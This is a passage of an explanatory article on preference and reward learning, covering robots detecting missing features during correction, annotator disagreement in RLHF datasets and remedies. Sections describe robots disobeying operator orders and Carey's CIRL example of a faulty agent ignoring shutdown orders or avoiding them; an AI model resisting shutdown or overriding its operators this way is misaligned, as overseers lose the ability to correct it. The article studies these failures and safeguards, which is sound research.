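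where $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the average score gap. In the hurry world, if the same people are always in a hurry, $J_1$ is 0.53 and $J_2$ is 0.17, so the numerator is 0.53 − 0.7² = 0.04. This is the same 0.04 that the repeat test measures. Dividing by the squared slope gives about 1.14, close to the true variance of 1.21. In the same-odds world, $J_1$ is 0.49 and the estimate is zero.

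The second model can learn from a person's votes on two different questions, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice, but it then has to extrapolate to repeated comparisons it may never have seen. The researchers tested the correction based on this estimate only in an artificial setting with 40 possible prompts and 40 possible answers. Like the repeat test, the method detects only differences between people that last from one vote to the next.

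## Can a machine notice while it is being corrected that it lacks a feature?

Most of the tests so far need a collected dataset, but a robot has to respond to a correction at once. If it lacks the feature the operator cares about, it may draw the wrong conclusion and act on it before anyone looks at the data. So researchers have looked for signs of a missing feature in the orders and corrections themselves.

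### Orders that a robot may disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders but doesn't have to follow them. In each round, the operator orders one of several actions. The robot knows each action's features and scores the action by a weighted sum of them. It estimates the operator's weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated score, whether or not the operator ordered it.

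A robot can sometimes do better by disobeying, because operators make mistakes. Milli and colleagues assume that operators are more likely to choose better actions, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Their beta is the inverse of the one used so far, so their usual setting of 2 is a beta of 0.5 here. At that setting, an operator choosing between two actions 2 points apart orders the better one 73% of the time. A robot that knew the weights would always take the better action, and would average about 0.54 points more per order than a robot that always obeyed. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that always obeying is best only if the operator never errs.

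The proofs assume that the robot has the right features. Suppose a delivery robot describes routes only by their length, while the operator wants it to keep away from a room where a baby is sleeping. If the routes that avoid the room are usually longer, the robot learns that the operator likes long routes. One day the longest route goes past the room, and the operator orders a shorter one that avoids it. The robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the longest route, whereas an obedient robot would have taken the shorter one.

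In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than a robot with exactly the right features, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. In time they learned to ignore the extra features and reached the largest possible gain. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure should give the robot too many features rather than too few.

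### A test during the first ten orders

They also propose a way for the robot to check its features. During a *burn-in* period of, say, ten orders, the robot obeys. For each order, it calculates the *maximum-likelihood estimate* from that order alone, which is the set of weights that would make the order most probable. It then checks whether a robot with those weights would have chosen the same action. If the share of orders that pass is well below one, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates.

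The test works because a single order is easy to explain. If any weights make the ordered action best, larger weights in the same proportions make the order more probable still, so the estimate grows without limit unless the designer caps the size of the weights. With a high enough cap, the estimate always reproduces an order that some weights could make best, so an order fails the check only if no weights could do so. This doesn't hold for a robot that starts with a prior belief about the weights, because the prior may lead it to reject an order that some weights could make best.

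The delivery robot compares its ten routes only by length, so the best route is the shortest if the weight on length is negative and the longest if it is positive. Length can't explain an order to take a route of medium length, so such an order is evidence that the robot's features are incomplete.

In the simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders in this way did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But ten orders give a coarse measure, so if the robot tolerates only failure rates below 10%, a single inexplicable order will make it obey permanently.

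The test also loses its power as the robot gains features. With two features, each action is a point on a plane, and some weights make an action best only if its point is a corner of the shape that a rubber band would form around all ten. More features mean more directions in which a point can stick out. For ten actions whose features come independently from a normal distribution, as in the simulations, the averages are:

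| Features the robot has | Actions out of ten that could be best | Chance that ten unrelated orders all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 100% |

In the last column, the orders depend only on features the robot lacks, which should be the easiest case to detect. But with nine features, every action is a corner unless the points happen to line up in a special way, so every order passes the test. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the operators' preferences depended on ten features. A robot that lacked one of them would have had nine, so every order would have passed.

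With few features, the test has the opposite weakness. Suppose the operator cares only about length, with a weight of 1 and a beta of 0.5. The operator's choices are then so random that only about a quarter of the orders will be for the shortest or longest of ten routes, and the robot would wrongly conclude that it lacks a feature. Milli and colleagues' reasoning requires orders that the features can't explain to be rare when the features are right. With few features, only fairly reliable operators meet that requirement.

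Assuming the wrong beta does no harm in itself. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions whatever beta it assumes, because changing beta only rescales all the weights.

### Situational confidence

Bobu and colleagues, whose robot arm was described earlier, have the robot estimate beta. It considers many combinations of an objective and a beta, and updates the probability of each whenever it receives a demonstration or correction. They call the estimate of beta *situational confidence*.

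When an operator guides the arm along a path, the robot compares that path with many alternatives. If the path scores better than nearly all of them under some objective, a high beta for that objective explains the demonstration well. If the path scores only moderately well, a high beta would make it very improbable, so a low beta fits better. The robot flags the demonstration when the most probable beta is below a threshold for every objective it can represent.

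The robot considers only weight vectors of length one, to set the scale of beta. Even then, a beta of 3 doesn't mean the same thing in every setting, and Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold.

They tested the method with 12 people, who moved a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. There were four situations:

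- **The feature was present.** Participants kept the cup away from the laptop. In 10 of the 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right objective with high confidence.
- **The feature was missing.** Participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent. The estimates of beta were low for every objective.
- **A known feature stood in for the missing one.** Participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
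- **The feature was present but hard to demonstrate.** Participants kept the cup close to the table. The robot's ideal path went straight down and then along the surface, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy.

The third situation is a missed detection, and the fourth comes close to a false alarm. More data helped with both. In the third, some participants had taken paths without regard to the laptop, and the combined data lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation. In the fourth, all 12 table demonstrations together clearly supported the right objective.

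Combining demonstrations can also reduce confidence when no feature is missing. In the first situation, the most probable beta was about 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12, because two people came too close to the laptop and a single beta had to fit every demonstration. If a developer set the threshold using only perfect demonstrations, the system might therefore report a missing feature because of a couple of clumsy ones.

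Adding the missing feature wouldn't always settle what the person wanted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which analyses how robots infer goals from actions, proves that one action may leave the robot uncertain even if the right goal is on its list and the person never errs. This can happen when an action is best for two goals. For example, suppose a path is the only best way to avoid the person and one of two equally good ways to avoid the laptop. If the robot initially considers the goals equally likely, seeing that path raises its belief that the goal is to avoid the person only to two thirds, even when that is the true goal.

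### Estimating beta from a push

A robot that someone pushes in the middle of a task has no time to check hundreds of combinations, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. The robot calculates how the push $u$ would change the features of its planned path, then finds the gentlest push, $u^*$, that would have changed them by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something the robot's features don't capture.

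Under their approximations, the likelihood of the push is proportional to

$$\beta^{k/2}\, e^{-\beta\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight people give to saving effort. The value of beta that maximises this is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Suppose the arm has seven joints, so $k$ is 7, and $\lambda$ is 1. If someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, the squared size of the push might be 10 when 9 would have lowered the cup as much, which gives a beta of 3.5. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly. If the squared size of that push is also 10, but a push with a squared size of 1 would have lowered the cup as much, beta is about 0.39.

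The robot then decides how much to learn:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the current weights, $\alpha$ is the size of a normal learning step, and the bracketed term is the change in the path's features. The weights measure cost, so the update lowers the weight of a feature that the push increased. The new term is $w$, the estimated probability that the robot's features can explain the push. Ordinary methods in effect set $w$ to 1. When $w$ is close to 0, the robot learns almost nothing from the push.

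To connect beta with $w$, the researchers needed examples in which they knew whether the robot had the feature being corrected. They recruited 12 more people and told them which feature to correct, then recalculated beta with that feature included in the robot's list or left out. Estimates of beta were significantly higher when the feature was included.

In the final study, another 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared in one task where the robot had the relevant feature and in another where it didn't. The researchers compared their method with one that used a fixed beta.

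| Measure | Feature present | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the features of the final path and the ideal one | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with estimated beta (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Smaller with estimated beta (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright. Situational confidence only stopped the robot from changing its height for no reason.

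### What low confidence can mean

Bobu and colleagues consider their biggest limitation to be that a robot that can represent many objectives may explain the person's input fairly well without having the right one. For instance, suppose that each wrong objective fits half of all situations by coincidence, independently of the others. Of 100 wrong objectives, about three would fit all of the first five situations, and probably none would fit all of the first ten. Of a million wrong objectives, about a thousand would still fit all ten. The only remedy the researchers see is more input from more varied situations.

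Their method also can't distinguish wrong objectives from a wrong model of how people choose. In the table demonstrations, the robot had the right feature, but its model predicted movements that few people made.

A wrong model of the person doesn't always produce low confidence. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. That explanation fits the choice perfectly, so the robot has no poor fit to detect.

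In one simulation by Freedman and colleagues, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because the person didn't choose that route, the robot learned badly wrong preferences. The researchers point out that such a mistaken assumption is easy to detect only when the person does something the robot had thought impossible.

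Even if a robot correctly detects that it lacks a feature, it still has to decide how to respond. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys an order it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone might stop and ask for clarification, but that an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. These responses differ partly because an order names a complete action, which the robot can follow without understanding it, while a push affects only a moment of the task and the robot still has to choose the rest of the path. But if the robot dismisses every push it can't explain, the person may have to correct the same fault repeatedly, and if the fault is serious, stopping would be much safer.

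### Learners that ignore correction

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an extreme example of a learner that disregards correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but has to learn what that reward is. Earlier work had shown that such a robot has a reason to accept being switched off, because the order is evidence of what the person wants. Carey asks what happens if the robot's reward function contains a mistake.

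In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But a programmer has a 10% chance of having got the sign wrong, and the robot would then calculate the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

A robot with this error always prefers the risky action, whatever it learns about $\theta$. In 5% of cases it has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so it loses 50 points, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding an order to shut down doesn't help. The robot expects a reward of 2 or 54 for continuing, so it ignores the order, even though it assumes that people give wrong orders less than 1% of the time.

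A sign error differs from a missing feature, but in both cases the robot's hypotheses exclude the truth, so more evidence can't lead the robot to it. If the game had a burn-in period, Milli and colleagues' test would catch the sign error. Under the faulty function, no value of $\theta$ makes the safe action best, so none could explain an order to take it.

Carey therefore offers a second example, in which the test fails. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action. The robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the burn-in. Once it starts acting for itself, it performs the bad action whenever it chooses the combined one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore orders to shut down.

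Here the missing variable is the difference between the two actions. Situational confidence would also fail, because the robot sees someone making the same choice every time and would estimate a high beta. All these tests rely on feedback that the robot can't explain, so they can't detect a distinction that is missing from its record of the feedback.

Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, separately checked module that shuts the system down on command, even if the rest of the software is wrong, so it doesn't depend on the robot noticing its mistake. In the first example, if the robot must obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the point where it could receive the order, and the reward adjustments Carey tried didn't reliably prevent this.

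People disagree about how far this counts against earlier work. According to the blog post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, the framework's creators never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Even if so, the designer of any real robot has to allow for programming errors.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a system could develop such a blind spot after deployment. A system that modifies itself to score better on a narrow measure might discard distinctions that don't seem to improve its score but that it needs to represent ideas such as consent or deception. Human corrections about those ideas would then look to the system like noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as part of a theoretical classification and doesn't claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

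### Recent systems

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the single beta with one for each feature. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pay little attention to the laptop, so the cup's angle will hardly vary between demonstrations while its distance from the laptop varies a lot. The robot compares each feature's variance with simulations in which a controller either optimised that feature or ignored it. A variance typical of the simulations where the controller ignored the feature suggests that the person didn't teach it properly.

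High variance could also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature. As with a single beta, the robot can't separate the feature's beta from its weight using demonstrations alone, so it must ask which is low. In simulations with four relevant features, one or two of them badly taught, a robot that used this test to decide what to ask about generally learned faster than one that chose features at random. But the user study doesn't show how well the test works on real people, because the researchers always told the robot which feature to ask about.

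False alarms can also set learning back. In the follow-up *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot discards what it has learned about any feature that the test flags. When the test wrongly flagged a feature that the person had taught well, the robot started from a worse position and needed more answers to recover.

Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they can find a feature the person neglected only if it is on the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses verbal corrections to find unlisted features. A language model checks whether the robot's current features cover the correction and proposes a new one if they don't. A correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" can reveal a missing feature immediately, without a threshold for beta or a series of demonstrations.

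In a simple navigation task where the only problem was a missing feature, this system earned the highest possible reward. Asking the same language model once, in general terms, to revise the features scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best). Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm in their own words and rated the system better than two alternatives at understanding their intentions.

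These results cover the robot's behaviour and how people rated it, but not how often the language model correctly judged whether a feature was missing. The tasks also involved widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers say the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which a designer is least likely to have listed. The method also ignores information in a correction about how strong a preference is. If the robot already has a feature for distance from the laptop, "stay *even further* away from the laptop" doesn't require a new one, and the method learns nothing from the word "further".

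Many modern robots learn a *policy*, a direct mapping from sensor readings to actions, often without a list of features. Bobu and colleagues' warning about expressive models applies strongly here, because a large neural network can fit almost any correction. *MILE* (2025) trains a policy from the moments when a person takes over from the robot. It assumes the person is a noisy expert who follows the true reward, so it treats an intervention that looks poorly chosen as noise.

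For language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies beta between comparisons, lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgment. With situational confidence, the learner instead infers a low beta from feedback it can't explain. A developer could use the first method to discount unreliable answers, but a low beta assigned in advance wouldn't show that the reward model lacked a feature.

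## What should be done once a missing variable is suspected?

A poor fit or a low estimate of beta gives a developer reason to look for the cause, and the right remedy depends on that cause. For example, collecting more votes helps with noise but doesn't help if operators have interpreted the instructions differently.

### Reading the disagreements

One way to start is to read the cases on which people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, allowing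 more than one cause per pair.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
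| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its categories describe how the answers differed. Almost any two answers differ in length, so annotators who picked at random between a long answer and a short one would also seem to disagree about length. Leaving out slight preferences makes chance a less likely explanation, but the analysis did not use repeated judgments, which would have tested for chance directly. The researchers' own labels also agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

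Ordinary reward models did not detect these disputes. A useful model would give a disputed pair of answers a smaller score gap than an agreed one. When Zhang and colleagues compared disputed and agreed pairs, six single-score models did this only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every vote instead of the majority choice made no real difference. The mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning identified the disputed pair 55% to 57% of the time. The researchers' own versions, which also learned from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, did so 58% to 65% of the time. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which pairs to read first, but not to determine whether people would disagree about a particular pair.

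### Extracting features from the answers

Reading doesn't scale to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and readers tend to find what they expect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, automated the search in four steps:

1. A program converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
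2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, using only about four for each pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it matches the feature on new pairs.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

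Across seven datasets, these features predicted votes with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

The results also show that preferences can conflict strongly between datasets that developers might merge. In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised win rates on Reddit but lowered them in HH-RLHF.

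If the data also include who cast each vote, the same features can reveal what people disagree about. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators disagreed most about whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Lists were more popular overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Using 16 of each person's conversations to learn an individual weight for this one feature improved predictions by only about 1%.

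Since the features come from the text of the answers, the method could not reveal that some operators were in a hurry. It is also poorly suited to finding factual errors. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

### Inferring groups without labels

A developer who suspects that operators fall into types, but has no record of the types, can try to infer them from the votes. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with *expectation-maximization*, a standard algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first calculates how likely each operator is to belong to each type, given the current model of every type:

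$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(v_{ij})}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(v_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of operators in type $k$, and $P_k(v_{ij})$ is the probability that someone of that type would cast operator $i$'s vote $j$. It then retrains each type's model, weighting every operator's votes by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

Suppose two types are equally common and, under the current models, one type chooses detailed answers 90% of the time and the other 50%. An operator who chose the detailed answer in all three comparisons belongs to the first type with probability 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.5³), or about 85%. After a single vote for the detailed answer, the probability would be only about 64%, so the method needs several votes from each person.

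Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated people who answered opinion-poll questions as respondents in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan would. The algorithm had no country labels. Its best model for each country predicted 73.5% of choices on average, compared with 73.0% for a single model trained on everyone. Models trained with the true country labels reached only 74.0%, so there was little accuracy to gain. The algorithm's models did, however, separate chosen from rejected answers by wider margins than the single model.

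*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that describes each person by a list of continuous numbers, $z$, instead of assigning them to one of a few types. The method trains two networks together. An encoder reads several of a person's votes and produces a probability distribution over $z$, and a reward model scores answers using both the text and $z$. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a standard starting distribution unless the votes justify moving it. The system can adapt to a new person without retraining, using a short survey of two to eight comparisons.

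In a test with two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, the method predicted 75% of choices, compared with 50% for a Bradley-Terry model. The gap is this large partly because Poddar and colleagues had removed every pair on which the users agreed, so a model without information about which user was choosing could do little better than chance. They acknowledge that they used simulated users because no large dataset of realistic, diverse preferences existed.

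### Groups that are not there

An algorithm set to find two groups can find them among identical people. Suppose each operator in the same-odds world votes on ten different questions, choosing the detailed answer with probability 0.7 each time. By chance, about 38% of them will choose it eight or more times. A simple clustering method could split the operators there, producing one group that chose detailed answers 85% of the time and another that chose them 61% of the time. On their next ten questions, both groups would choose detailed answers about 70% of the time.

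The obvious check is to sort operators by some of their votes and see whether the groups predict their other votes. A developer can also generate artificial votes from a model with only one type of operator, run the same algorithm on them, and see how distinct the resulting groups are. If the real groups are no more distinct than the artificial ones, there is no reason to believe the real groups reflect different types.

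Even groups that pass may not reflect natural divisions. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a spectrum, which their method divides into a chosen number of types. Running the algorithm from several starting points would show how stable those types are.

The penalty in variational preference learning gives it some protection against inventing groups. When Poddar and colleagues trained it on data with a single set of preferences, it did as well as Bradley-Terry. But it can also miss real groups. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes cases where $z$ stops carrying any information about the user and the reward model stops using it. To check for this, a developer can reverse all of a person's votes. If the encoder gives the reversed votes the same $z$ as the originals, it has learned nothing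 about the person, and its failure to separate people is not evidence that they agree.

### Teaching a robot the missing feature

A person correcting a robot often knows which feature is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* lets them teach that feature directly. When the robot's estimate of beta is low, it asks for a *feature trace*, in which the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach "close to the laptop", they would start with the cup above the laptop and move it steadily away.

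The robot assumes that the feature decreases along the trace, so each position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 20 recorded positions gives 190 such comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using a Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot adds the feature to its list. It then uses the original correction to estimate how much the person cares about the new feature.

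The alternative was to collect demonstrations of the whole task and have a network learn the objective from scratch. In experiments with a seven-joint arm and a user study in simulation, feature traces needed less data and produced objectives that generalized better to new situations. This makes sense because a trace isolates one feature instead of mixing together everything the person cares about, as a demonstration does. But the person must be able to identify the missing feature and physically move the robot along it, which is easy for distance and much harder for something like politeness.

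### Matching the remedy to the cause

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language annotation, divides its sources into the data, the task and the annotators. It notes that each source can produce systematic variation, which a model can learn, or random variation, which it can't. For a developer choosing what to do next, a slightly different division is more useful:

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
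|---|---|---|
| Random error | Operators often change their answers on repeats | More votes and averaging |
| Lasting differences between people | Each operator is consistent, but they disagree with each other | Record who voted, or choose a rule for combining preferences |
| An unrecorded situation | An operator's choices change with the occasion | Record the situation and give it to the learner |
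| An ambiguous criterion | Operators describe the task differently | Clearer instructions and new votes |
| Limited knowledge | Experts choose differently on checkable questions | Model what each operator can judge |

Averaging works well when errors are random and independent. If each operator identifies the better answer 70% of the time, the majority of eleven operators will be right 92% of the time. But if the operators fall into two camps that prefer different answers, ten more votes only give a more precise estimate of each camp's size.

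When people differ, a developer who can identify each user may be able to give them different answers. Otherwise, everyone gets the same answer, and the developer needs an explicit rule for choosing it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for maximising the average reward across types of user, which the system can learn to do reliably if every type gives feedback on each comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest *regret* of any group, where regret is how much a group loses compared with having a system designed for it alone. In their opinion-poll experiment, this reduced the worst group's regret from 3.18 to 1.73.

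In the college-aid example, both rules favour mentioning the Pell Grant. Leaving it out lowers low-income students' utility by 10 units, whereas mentioning it lowers the other students' utility by 1. If only 5% of students were from low-income families, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.45, but its largest regret would still be 1, compared with 10 for leaving it out. The two rules would then favour different answers, and statistics can't determine which rule is fair.

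### Unclear criteria and limited knowledge

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) illustrates an ambiguous criterion with a tired user who asks for health advice. One annotator prioritizes accuracy, another referral to a doctor, and a third calming the user. Each prefers a different answer, and a vote for the "better" one doesn't record which principle the annotator applied. The paper concludes that annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had too much freedom to choose between principles and often used it arbitrarily.

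Instructions can narrow the criterion annotators use. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to focus on the substance of an answer. A language model then classified the reasons they gave, and found that 90.1% concerned the intended qualities or closely related ones, while only 5.9% concerned style. But stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a list of qualities doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other.

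Developers don't always want annotators to apply the same criterion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators were told to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric. Under those instructions, two annotators who weigh accuracy and reassurance differently are both doing the task correctly. A developer therefore has to know what the annotators were told before deciding whether their disagreement is a defect.

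Limited knowledge is harder to notice because operators who miss the same error may all agree. Suppose the detailed answer contains a factual error that 30% of operators spot, and all operators reject answers they know are wrong. The detailed answer then wins 70% to 30%, as in the two-camps world. More votes would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, and clearer instructions would not help operators who cannot see the mistake.

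*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. In the example above, a developer could plant known errors in some answers to measure how often operators notice them. If operators noticed only 30% of the errors, their votes would be compatible with a universal preference for correct answers, but some people might prefer the detailed answer despite its error. The developer could check by pointing out the error and asking for a second vote.

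### When several answers are acceptable

Some disagreements need no remedy because both answers are fine. *Hidden Consensus*, a 2026 study set in Malaysia, gives the example of the year the country became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined, so people may reasonably give either year. If they have to choose one on a form, their votes will split, and a reward model will learn that one year is better.

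The researchers instead let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had approval from two or more participants. The third answer in each set came top for only 14 prompts but had majority approval for 73. The paper argues that forced choices can create the convergence on a single answer that RLHF assumes.

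The 79% figure doesn't show that the approvals reflected considered views. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, some approved of a practical answer, others approved of one that balanced principle against career, and they could explain why.

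The proposal to keep the whole set of acceptable answers makes sense for questions like the independence date, where a chatbot could give both dates. But people can find two answers acceptable and still much prefer one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting ratings as well as comparisons, because a choice between two answers loses detail even when the dataset records who made it. Ratings could distinguish "either will do" from "both are tolerable, but this one is far better".

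### Asking and deferring

Until the developer knows the cause, the system can ask the user. In the college-aid example, asking students whether they needed financial help would gain them 0.8 units more on average than always mentioning the grant, so the question is worthwhile if the lost time and annoyance amount to less than that for each student.

It helps to ask questions that different kinds of people answer differently. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the comparisons that would reveal the most about $z$, and matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions. Their method still outperformed earlier methods when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

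Common training and evaluation methods discourage models from asking clarifying questions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to unclear requests, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.9 out of 10, while those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5. Human votes can have the same effect. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's win rate by 7 percentage points. An annotator who compares single replies sees the inconvenience of a question but not the better answer that might follow, so the length of the conversation is a missing variable. Judging whole conversations would correct this.

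The system should ask the person about outcomes, because the person may be wrong about which actions lead to them. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has confused the switches. If the robot asks which switch to press, the supervisor will confidently name the wrong one. No reward function that the supervisor would approve leads to the safe state. The robot should ask questions such as whether it should ever end up in a particular state, and admit when it can't meet the supervisor's expectations.

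As a stopgap when nobody is available to answer, the system can defer to the last instruction, as in the burn-in rule for robots, or prefer options with a good worst-case score.

### Variables to control for instead of satisfying

Giving a learner every variable that predicts feedback and letting it produce whatever people choose may not serve them well, because predicting people's votes is a different aim from serving them. For example, if operators choose the first answer 60% of the time, a model that knows the order will predict their votes better, but appearing first doesn't make an answer more useful to anyone.

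Order, wording and fatigue are usually variables of this kind. The developer should *control* for them by including them when fitting the model, then holding them at a neutral value when scoring answers. For presentation order, this means estimating the first-position bonus $h$ and setting it to zero. Designing the comparison so that the effect cancels out is better still. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real posts from online platforms, randomised the order for each item so that neither kind of answer would benefit from its position overall.

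Hurry could belong in either category. If annotators rush because they are paid by the item, their preference for short answers is weak evidence of what users want, and the developer should control for it. If the users themselves are in a hurry, a short answer may be what they need. The developer therefore needs to know whether the condition that affected the feedback will also affect the person receiving the answer.

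Controlling for a variable can also remove useful information. Movva and colleagues hold length constant because many datasets favour long answers, but some long answers win because they are more complete. Their results also show why a developer should read examples before acting on a pattern. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, even though three-quarters of annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model that learned to penalise the topic would give good answers about the environment lower scores.

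Sometimes a feature predicts what people really want, and the developer decides not to provide it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which people had favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no loss on other skills. The preference for unsafe answers was among the strongest in the dataset, so the votes were not noise. Reversing them overruled the voters, and a developer who calls this data cleaning hides the decision from anyone who might object. The researchers also suggest adapting to individual users only on low-risk features such as paragraphs and lists, and not on politics, where giving each person what they favour could trap them in an echo chamber.
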